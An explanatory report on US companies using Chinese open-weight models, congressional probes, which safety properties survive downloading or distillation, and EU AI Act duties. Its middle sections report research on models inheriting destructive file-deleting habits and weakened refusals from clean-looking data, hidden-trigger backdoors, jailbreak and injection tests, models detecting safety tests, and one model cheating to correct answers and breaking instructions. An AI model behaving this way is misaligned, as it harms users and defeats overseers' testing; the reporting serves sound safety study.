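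DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the company had approved 25 Chinese model families and put them to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as spending $5,000 or more on running each one. Twenty-five families at exactly $5,000 each would have cost only $125,000, so the number shows how freely DoorDash's engineers could choose these models, but not how much of the company's work the models do. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. It could move most of the other uses to different models almost immediately.

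Airbnb and DoorDash came to the committees' attention because their leaders had publicly discussed the models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The letter to DoorDash cited a post by its co-founder Andy Fang about giving simpler AI work to Kimi K2.6. An outside developer had exposed Cursor's use, so all three companies were already known to use the models when the committees examined them. The chairmen call the three cases illustrative, and the cases can't show how common undisclosed use is.

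### Why companies choose these models

*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Chesky said he chose Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". In their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen also acknowledge that the models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more room for customisation.

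Cursor had a further reason to use an open-weight model, because it depends on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, its competitors. The Decoder points out that this dependence limits Cursor's freedom to set prices. With downloaded weights, Cursor can train a model for its own product without asking a competitor.

Cursor also had few strong American open-weight models to choose from. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion per token, whereas OpenAI's largest open model at the time had about 120 billion and used 5.1 billion. VentureBeat argues that OpenAI's model was too small for long coding tasks. That explanation is VentureBeat's own, since Cursor's technical report doesn't discuss OpenAI's model, but the shortage seems real. In the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the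 best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

American companies have domestic options. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling. But Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on outputs from Kimi, Moonshot's Chinese model, so a company that picks Inkling doesn't fully avoid the influence of Chinese models.

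### What domestic hosting solves

A company sends its customers' data to China, as many people worry, when it uses a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers there. Downloaded weights run wherever the company puts them. The guest's message to Airbnb goes to an American server, which calculates the answer. The committees accept that this makes it much less likely that customers' data will go straight to China.

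Hosting also gives the company some independence from developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which can't withdraw a downloaded copy or change how it behaves. But they can change the terms for the next version. The chairmen report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could then keep its old model but fall behind competitors who get the new one.

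Hosting a model on a domestic server helps a company comply with rules about where personal data may go, but it doesn't change what the developer trained into the weights, such as the forbidden topics in Qwen described in CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. Domestic hosting also gives Airbnb no information about which tests Alibaba ran during training, and it can't make up for tests that nobody ran.

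### How widespread the practice is

A company's spending doesn't reliably show whether it uses Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. They still pay for computing, but that money goes to whoever runs the servers, so their accounts would show no payments to Alibaba.

Spending figures also understate how much companies use low-priced models. Suppose a company sends half its AI work to an American model and half to a Chinese one that costs a tenth as much per token. The Chinese model then accounts for only about 9% of the spending.

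Researchers therefore count downloads or tokens. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model platform over the preceding year, according to the House report. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, relays figures that Hugging Face published in August. Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, which had an incentive to publicise the numbers, but they come from Hugging Face, an American company.

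Qwen's lead of about seven to one over Google in downloads is probably too large to be explained by counting methods alone. But download counts don't measure how much a model is used. An automated system may download the same model every time it starts, adding thousands of downloads for one small project, while Airbnb could download Qwen once and use it for 80,000 exchanges a day. The counts also cover the whole world, so they don't show what share of American companies use Chinese models.

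The Qwen team's own count of more than 300,000 derived models has the opposite weakness, because it can include only models whose origin is visible. When a company fine-tunes Qwen privately and sells access under another name, as Cursor did with Kimi, the resulting model is probably missing from the count.

OpenRouter measures actual use in tokens. Its three most popular models in October 2026 were all Chinese, according to Reuters. But its data cover only the traffic that passes through it, which leaves out companies that run models on their own servers. Its customers can also switch models easily and may be unusually sensitive to price.

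According to all of these sources, Chinese open-weight models are very widely used, but none of the sources can establish how many American products contain one. Reuters reports that the Trump administration is considering requiring companies to disclose their use of these models. This would produce better figures if companies knew and reported which models were in the products they buy.

### The dispute over the House report

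The House report, by the two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, argues for a policy as well as presenting evidence. It recommends, among other things, banning Chinese-developed models in federal contract work. Bot Mutiny read the pages on the three companies and found no allegation there that any of them had broken a law.

The companies have said little in public. None of them immediately responded to questions about the report, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). In July a DoorDash spokesperson said the company supported American AI leadership and looked forward to discussing how it used AI safely, including American frontier models and open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) described the talks with Airbnb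 and Anysphere as productive.

Chinese commentators were much blunter. In Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, called the investigation "brazen interference" in normal commercial decisions and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers. Li Yong, of the China Society for World Trade Organization Studies, argued that the investigation protected the leading American AI firms. The article quotes no one who disagrees, but Xiang's prediction about costs is plausible, since the chairmen name lower cost as a reason for using the models. Neither man discusses the customers who bought Composer 2 without knowing what was in it.

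Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security and safety to save money up front. Airbnb's decision to run Qwen on American servers is evidence against such a broad claim.

The chairmen mainly compare the models to Huawei and ZTE's cheap network equipment, which spread across the United States until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. One embedded model might take six months to replace, but the company could drop most of the others almost at once. Nobody could remove equipment from thousands of radio masts that quickly.

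Cursor's plans also suggest that a company with enough money can move away from a Chinese base model. According to Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026), Cursor announced in June that it would train its next model from scratch with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, using more than 100,000 chips, and that the model would have at least 1.5 trillion weights. SpaceX was buying Cursor for $60 billion in stock at the time, and few importers can expect that kind of help.

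The chairmen make a stronger argument when they say that models are harder to find than equipment. An inspector can locate a Huawei radio by looking at the mast, but Cursor's customers had no comparable way to find Kimi inside Composer 2. Fynn found it only because Cursor had left the name in its traffic.

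## Which safety properties survive the transfer

Cursor knew which model it had downloaded, but an importer also needs to know what came with the model. A transfer can involve four things. Capability is what the model can do, such as writing code. Trained safeguards are habits the developer trained into the model, above all refusing dangerous requests. Unwanted dispositions are tendencies the importer didn't ask for, such as deleting files without checking or avoiding certain political topics. External protections are the filters, monitoring and account controls around a hosted model.

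| | Downloaded weights | Training on another model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | All of it | Part of it, mostly in areas the prompts covered |
| Trained safeguards | Present at first, but easy to damage | Few, unless the answers include refusals |
| Unwanted dispositions | All of them | Some, occasionally through answers that look harmless |
| External protections | None | None |

### Why capability travels more easily than safeguards

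A student model learns from whatever examples it gets. According to Anthropic, MiniMax's prompts to Claude targeted coding and software tool use. Answers to such prompts include a lot of good code and very few refusals, and a developer who discards poor replies will probably discard the refusals too. The student can get much better at programming without learning when Claude would refuse.

*A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes an asymmetry between capability and governance. The worrying case is a student model that is close to its teacher in useful capability but far from it in the properties that keep a model under control, such as consistent refusals and stable behaviour when a user rewords a request. Wei and Shu propose designing models that perform well only while their internal states stay within certain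 limits, so that a copy without the limits would also lose the performance. They ran no experiments and deliberately left out the implementation, so the remedy is still a hypothesis.

A downloaded model keeps its refusals because they are in the weights. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals cheaply, and importers can also weaken them by accident. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on entirely benign data made a model less safe. They conclude that an evaluation of a published model is weak evidence about the models that other people derive from it. A careful importer can also make a derived model safer than the original.

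External protections don't transfer by either route. When Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it described systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. Only the effects of the training are in the weights. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that a company running a Z.ai model on its own servers has to supply the access controls, logging, monitoring and red-team testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).

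### What American government tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests Chinese open-weight models much as a careful importer would, by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It is also part of a government that wants American AI to win. When NIST announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI describes its methods in some detail, and outsiders can repeat many of the tests on the same weights.

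CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) covers the model's capabilities and safeguards. Z.ai had released the model three weeks earlier. CAISI compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
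| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 roughly matches the American models in science and mathematics, where all four score close to the maximum. It is much weaker on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI has never published, so developers can't have trained on them. An importer who relied only on public benchmarks could easily overestimate the model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capability to be level with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

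More recent tests have focused on cyberattacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from 23 July. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI's newest assessment, from 17 September, ranks GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

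These gaps look large in points but amount to only months. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. So an importer can now download cyber abilities that only closed models had about half a year earlier.

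GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how CAISI asked. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI also tested whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents could hijack the model while it worked as an agent. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded. Attacks that CAISI tailored to each model needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones.

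In these safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' external filters and GLM-5.2 ran without any. The comparison is reasonable for an importer, who receives GLM-5.2 without filters, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai or the American developers are better at training a model to refuse.

An imported model can also bring censorship that many importers would not want. NIST's CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A company that tested the model only in English would miss most of the censorship and might learn of it when Chinese-speaking customers complained.

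### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Censorship predictably remains in downloaded weights, because the developer trained it in and the importer took everything. More surprisingly, a student model can acquire a trait from answers that have no visible connection to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026.

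In their best-known experiment, the teacher was a model that preferred a particular animal. The researchers fine-tuned the student, a copy of the original model without that preference, on sequences of numbers the teacher had written. The student then tended to prefer the same animal, although nothing in the numbers referred to it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that later researchers found harmful tendencies can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

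Some algebra shows why this can happen. Call the weights of the original model θ₀. Giving the teacher its trait moves its weights a short distance ε in a direction Δ, which has length 1:

θ_T = θ₀ + εΔ

The student also starts at θ₀, and one step of training changes its weights by δ. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the squared distance between student and teacher before and after the step. The change is

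|δ − εΔ|² − |εΔ|² = |δ|² − 2ε(δ·Δ)

The dot product δ·Δ is positive when the step points at least partly toward the teacher. If the step is also small enough, the second term outweighs the first, and the student moves closer to the teacher.

Imitation tends to make that dot product positive. Suppose the answer to some harmless question is a single number, and let g record how much the answer changes when each weight changes. The teacher's answer differs from the student's by about ε(g·Δ). Ordinary training closes part of this gap with a step δ = ηε(g·Δ)g, where η is a small positive number that sets the step size. Therefore

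δ·Δ = ηε(g·Δ)²

Because a square is never negative, a small enough imitation step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the question is about. If their answers differ, the step moves the student closer.

In a simple example, a teacher and a student model each have two weights, which start at 0. A model's answer to a question about numbers equals its first weight, and its preference for cats equals the sum of both weights. Adding the trait changes the teacher's weights to 0.3 and 0.4, so the teacher answers 0.3. One imitation step then raises the student's first weight from 0 to 0.1. This reduces the student's squared distance to the teacher from 0.25 to 0.20 and raises its preference for cats from 0 to 0.1, even though the question didn't mention cats.

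The result would be different if the liking for cats equalled the second weight minus the first. The teacher would still like cats, at 0.1, but the same step would lower the student's liking to −0.1. A student can therefore move closer to the teacher without acquiring a particular trait. In experiments, some animal preferences transfer well and others hardly at all.

### The shared starting model

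The algebra assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. In a different model, the answer to the question about numbers might depend on weights that have nothing to do with cats. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), subliminal learning does not appear when the two start from different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a direct test in which a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that liked cats, dogs or tigers. After training, the student chose dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1%, and chose cats and tigers less often too.

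Two more recent results make the rule less certain. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), preferences for trees and colours passed between different versions and sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models, and between Pythia and another small model, AMD-OLMo-1B. The effect was significant when the researchers pooled six preferences, but not for each one alone. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which closed providers usually hide but anyone with downloaded weights can see. The other result, from an experiment on AI agents described below, suggests weak transfer from a Llama model to a Qwen model.

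Hidden traits are therefore less of a worry for importers in the most publicised cases of distillation. Claude and DeepSeek's models start from different weights, so the evidence gives little reason to expect such traits to pass between them in bulk. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes Qwen on answers from someone else's modified Qwen. Qwen has so many derived models that such pairings must be fairly common, and the company may not know that the teacher was a Qwen model.

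The signal is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys it. An importer can't shuffle the lines of a program, but it could have a different model rewrite many other kinds of answers before training on them.

### Unsafe habits from filtered examples

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested the transfer of a habit that could do real damage: deleting things. They trained a small Llama model on tasks for which deletion was the right response, then had it plan harmless jobs, such as reading files and writing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "purge", and trained a fresh copy of the original Llama on the rest.

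The student then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could take either a destructive or a reversible action. In the single-turn version, it only stated a plan. In the multi-turn version, its commands took effect in a simulated environment, and it could investigate before acting.

| Model | Single-turn: destructive choice first | Multi-turn: destructive choice first | Multi-turn: ended with something destroyed |
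|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, no extra training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions, in the same format | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The increase of 34.3 percentage points is the difference between the student in the single-turn version and the original Llama. It overstates the effect of the teacher's habit, because even the student of a harmless teacher rose to 16.4%. Dang and colleagues explain that the training examples were short plans that acted at once, and that a model that learns to do this will sometimes destroy something. When the students could investigate first, the two comparison students fell back almost to the original rate. The deletion-prone teacher's student stayed 20.0 points above the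 student trained in the same format, and this gap is the better measure of the habit's effect.

Results varied widely between training runs. Three runs of the same single-turn experiment produced rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, showed increases of 29.3 and 16.2 points. When a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student, the average increase was 9.3 points, but one of the three runs ended well below the Qwen model's original rate. This is only suggestive evidence of transfer between model families.

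A second round of filtering did not reduce the effect. The researchers had another AI model check the 1,200 examples left after the first filter, and it flagged one as destructive. Training without that example made no improvement. The first filter had removed so many of the teacher's plans that the selection of remaining tasks may itself have conveyed information about the habit. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the larger models kept most of their examples and the habit still passed.

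Ordinary tests would probably not have detected the change. The student scored about as well as the original Llama in general knowledge, science and mathematics, and it usually obeyed explicit instructions not to delete anything. The difference appeared only when the instructions left the choice open, as they often do in real work.

Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher model to destroy things only when a certain phrase appeared, and its student models did not inherit the behaviour. This is mildly reassuring about hidden triggers, but the test was weak because the teacher had learned the behaviour less firmly.

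Cautious habits may also transfer. A student whose teacher preferred reversible actions chose them in 82.7% of cases where the task called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The filter had not removed reversible actions from the student's examples, so the student may have copied them. Even so, the result shows that an importer could use a careful teacher to make a student more careful, perhaps so careful that it annoys users.

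### How much of a weakened safeguard passes on

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured the effect on refusals. They weakened the refusals of two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by different amounts. Each teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless questions, and a student from the same original model trained on the answers. A control student trained on answers to the same questions from the unmodified teacher. The researchers then gave every model 100 harmful requests and counted unsafe responses. They defined the transfer ratio as

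τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

A ratio of 0 means that none of the weakening passed on, and 1 means that all of it did. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher gave unsafe responses to 92 requests, up from 4. Its student gave unsafe responses to 60, compared with 6 for the control, so the ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or about 0.61. For Llama, it is (33 − 2)/(97 − 1), or about 0.32.

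The two families also differed at milder settings. When the Llama teacher gave unsafe responses to 45 requests, its student did so for only 5. When a Qwen teacher gave unsafe responses to 59, its student did so for 25. Llama students kept refusing until their teacher had almost stopped, whereas Qwen students lost their refusals gradually.

Each student started with intact refusals and trained only on harmless questions, yet its refusals weakened. An importer can't assume that a well-behaved base model will stay well-behaved if the training examples look clean. König and colleagues did not test whether other kinds of interference with the teacher would have had the same effect. They also relied on a single AI judge, and at the strongest setting 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled, which makes the 0.32 measured there less reliable than the 0.25 measured one setting below.

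### How far these results apply to current models

CAISI's results apply directly to models that companies are downloading now, though each result soon goes out of date. The subliminal learning experiments are harder to apply. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and the largest model Dang and colleagues tested had 32 billion weights, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Like König and colleagues, they fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, on no more than about a thousand examples. An importer such as Cursor trains on far more data and then adds a long period of reinforcement learning. We can't tell from these experiments whether that extra training might remove an inherited habit or leave it untouched.

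They also cover only one round of distillation. Real chains can be longer, since a model trained on Nvidia's synthetic dataset could then teach another model. König and colleagues and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* treat the effect of several rounds as an open question.

The algebra does not depend on a model's size, so there is no obvious reason why the effect should disappear in larger models that share a starting point. Its strength in practice is much less certain. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that other researchers have found the effect brittle. In the paper's own measurements, the effect varied widely from trait to trait, and related traits tended to pass together, so an importer who finds one inherited habit should look for similar ones.

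### What an importer can repair

An importer can put its own filters and monitoring around a downloaded model, and Concordia AI's shutdown-script test of DeepSeek's model suggests that filters help. It can also fine-tune the model to refuse more. These measures work best for a company that keeps the model on its own servers. If it publishes the fine-tuned weights, other people can undo the fine-tuning as easily as the importer added it.

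*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a defence against subliminal learning that finds a hidden trait and blocks its transfer, even if no one knows beforehand what the trait is. So far the evidence comes from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The method also assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across different tasks, which would not be true of a trait that appears only with a hidden trigger.

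Some protections may last even when other people have the weights. Unlearning trains a model to lose a particular ability, but further training usually brings the ability back quickly. Bruce Lee and colleagues found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that the ability came back much more slowly in a new student model that started from random weights and learned only from the unlearned model's outputs. Starting from random weights also means that the two models don't share the starting point on which subliminal learning mostly depends, though the importer has to pay to train a new model.

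In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues intervened earlier, removing text about biological threats from the data before training models of about 7 billion weights. The models resisted much more retraining on that subject than models with conventional safeguards, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Only the original developer can filter data this way. Filtering also suits specialised biology better than hacking, because repairing software takes much the same knowledge as attacking it. Both papers used models far smaller than the leading open-weight models of 2026, so they are evidence that lasting protections are possible, but they don't show that any current Chinese or American download has them.

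### Checking the model and knowing its history

An importer can measure the finished model's capability with its own unpublished tasks, as CAISI did with PortBench. It can check refusals in every language its customers use, with both direct questions and multi-step tasks. It can look for habits like the one in Dang and colleagues' experiment by giving the model ambiguous jobs in a simulated environment. Such tests do find problems in current models. The security company Irregular, for example, found that GLM-5.3 had cheated its way to some correct answers and violated instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The importer should run these tests on the version it will deploy, after its own fine-tuning.

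A good safety test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves differently during tests. Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had almost none of this awareness a few months earlier and are now close to American ones. The problem affects domestic models too, but their developers can compare test results with records of training and ordinary use, which an importer rarely has. A behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase is even harder to detect, because nobody can try every phrase.

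To address these problems, the importer needs to know the model's history. If the importer knows the teacher was a modified version of the same base model, it has a reason to test for the teacher's faults. If it knows which data the developer removed, it can judge whether a missing ability is likely to stay missing. Whether the importer can obtain or confirm this history is a separate problem.

Some rules concern how a model was developed. In the hypothetical chain, C can give B's finished model the same test for dangerous abilities that A had to run, and the result may be accurate for the model C is about to sell. But C can't tell from the weights whether B paused partway through training to run that test, or what the unfinished model could have done in B's laboratory during training.

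## Which legal duties reach a model built elsewhere

C can't tell from the weights how B developed its model, but a law can still make someone responsible for the model when it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act does this by placing its duties for general-purpose AI models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. These duties apply wherever the provider is located.

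Placing a model on the market covers more than selling it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include examples such as offering a model through an API, putting it in a chatbot, and uploading the weights for download in the EU. Internal use also counts if a company needs the model to serve its customers. On this reading, Moonshot becomes a provider when it publishes Kimi's weights where Europeans can download them. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

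A provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content using an official template. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there.

### Recital 106 and copying done abroad

Recital 106 of the Act states unusually directly that every provider on the EU market should comply with the copyright duty "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training took place. The stated aim is fair competition, so that no provider gains an advantage "by applying lower copyright standards than those provided in the Union".

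EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for data, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. If a developer abroad trains on a French newspaper's archive despite such a reservation, the copying may be legal where it happened. But once the developer offers the model in the EU, its copyright policy should still have respected the reservation under Recital 106 of the AI Act.

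This rule applies to how a model was developed, even if that happened abroad, but it has weaknesses. The words about jurisdiction appear in a recital, which guides the interpretation of the law but creates no duty by itself. The binding provision, Article 53(1)(c), requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law but doesn't repeat those words. Copyright is also territorial, so a developer could argue that EU copyright law never applied to copying done in another country. The developer owes the duty to the regulator, which can fine it, but the duty gives the newspaper no right to payment.

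The Commission also doesn't require providers to retrain models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 if this is impossible for past actions, or if recovering the training records would be a disproportionate burden. To qualify, providers must disclose and justify this.

### The two compute levels

The guidelines use training compute to decide which models the rules cover. A model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level and perhaps 126 more, according to The Stack.

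The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold, which can be before training begins. A foreign developer that plans to sell in Europe thus takes on duties during development, as A did under the hypothetical process rule.

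For ordinary language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 32 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 2.9 × 10²⁴, operations. That is well above the lower level and less than a third of the upper one.

The upper level creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The provider of a model above that level can argue that it isn't among the most advanced. A model below it still poses systemic risk in law if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate such a model itself. But without the presumption, somebody has to assess the model's capabilities first, which takes longer than checking a compute figure.

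### When fine-tuning makes an importer responsible

An importer that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The Commission's usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the importer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for an original model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one that doesn't.

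Suppose a company downloads a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and fine-tunes it with 10²². The limit is a third of the original figure, or 10²⁴ operations, which is a hundred times what the company used. For a model with 32 billion weights, 10²² operations is enough to train on about 52 billion tokens, more than twice Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. So even a company that fine-tunes heavily can stay far below the limit. But it still has whatever duties apply to the AI system it sells, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

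The fallback value, a third of 10²³ or about 3.3 × 10²², is much stricter here, though the company in the example would still be below it. If the company had used 5 × 10²², it would be a provider only if it couldn't establish the original model's training compute. This gives importers a reason to choose models whose developers publish the training compute, or at least enough detail to estimate it.

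Importers that pass the limit have fairly light duties in most cases. They document only their own modification, and their copyright policy and training summary cover only the data they added. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the importer takes on all the duties of a systemic-risk provider. The European Commission's plain-language questions and answers describe the light duties for large modifications without mentioning this exception. The earlier *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) stated that modifiers' duties, including those for systemic risk, should be limited to their modifications, as appropriate.

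If Lee Robinson's figures are right, Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the Kimi base, which is nine times the one-third limit. Cursor would then be the provider of Composer 2 if it offers the model in the EU. Composer 2 might also pass 10²⁵, because the Commission counts the compute that produced a model's starting weights towards its cumulative total. That total would be four times Kimi's, so it would do so if Kimi had used more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. If the formula counts only the 32 billion weights that Kimi uses per token, Kimi would reach that figure after about 13 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount of training data for a large model.

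Lawyers disagree about whether a company that stays below the limit becomes a provider if it sells the model under another name. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible for small modifications, except when the modifying company markets the result under its own name or trademark. This exception would cover many rebranded models, including the one in the fine-tuning example if the company renamed it. The guidelines seem to conflict with this reading, because the Commission considers a modifier to be a provider "only if" the change is significant. But the Act's definition of a provider refers to the name on the product, so the courts may eventually have to decide.

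### Whether the teacher's training counts

Distillation is harder to classify because it depends on what the student model receives from the teacher. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a student and another 5 × 10²³ to generate synthetic data for it with a teacher that took 10²⁶ to train. If all three figures counted, the student would be at about ten times the systemic-risk threshold.

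The guidelines include the compute spent on generating synthetic data that isn't public, even for answers the developer discards. If it generates 100 answers and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. But the developer need not count the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation", so the student's total is 2.5 × 10²⁴, a quarter of the systemic-risk level. If the synthetic data are public, the developer need not count the compute that generated them either.

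The teacher's training does count if the student starts from the teacher's weights, for example when the developer removes some layers and trains the rest further. But if the teacher belongs to another company, the developer is a modifier, and its 2.5 × 10²⁴ is far below a third of 10²⁶.

| What the student receives | Compute that counts | Status in the EU | Who has the model provider's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
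| The teacher's answers, kept private | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, no presumption of systemic risk | The student's developer |
| The teacher's answers, from a public dataset | 2 × 10²⁴ | The same | The student's developer |
| The teacher's weights, from another company | about 10²⁶ | Presumed to pose systemic risk | The teacher's provider |

The importer does not take on the systemic-risk duties in any of these cases. A student model trained on another model's answers is below the threshold for those duties, and the duties stay with someone else when the importer takes the weights. A company that distils its own model may be treated differently, because the Commission regards later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle and mentions distillation when explaining why it defines a model so broadly.

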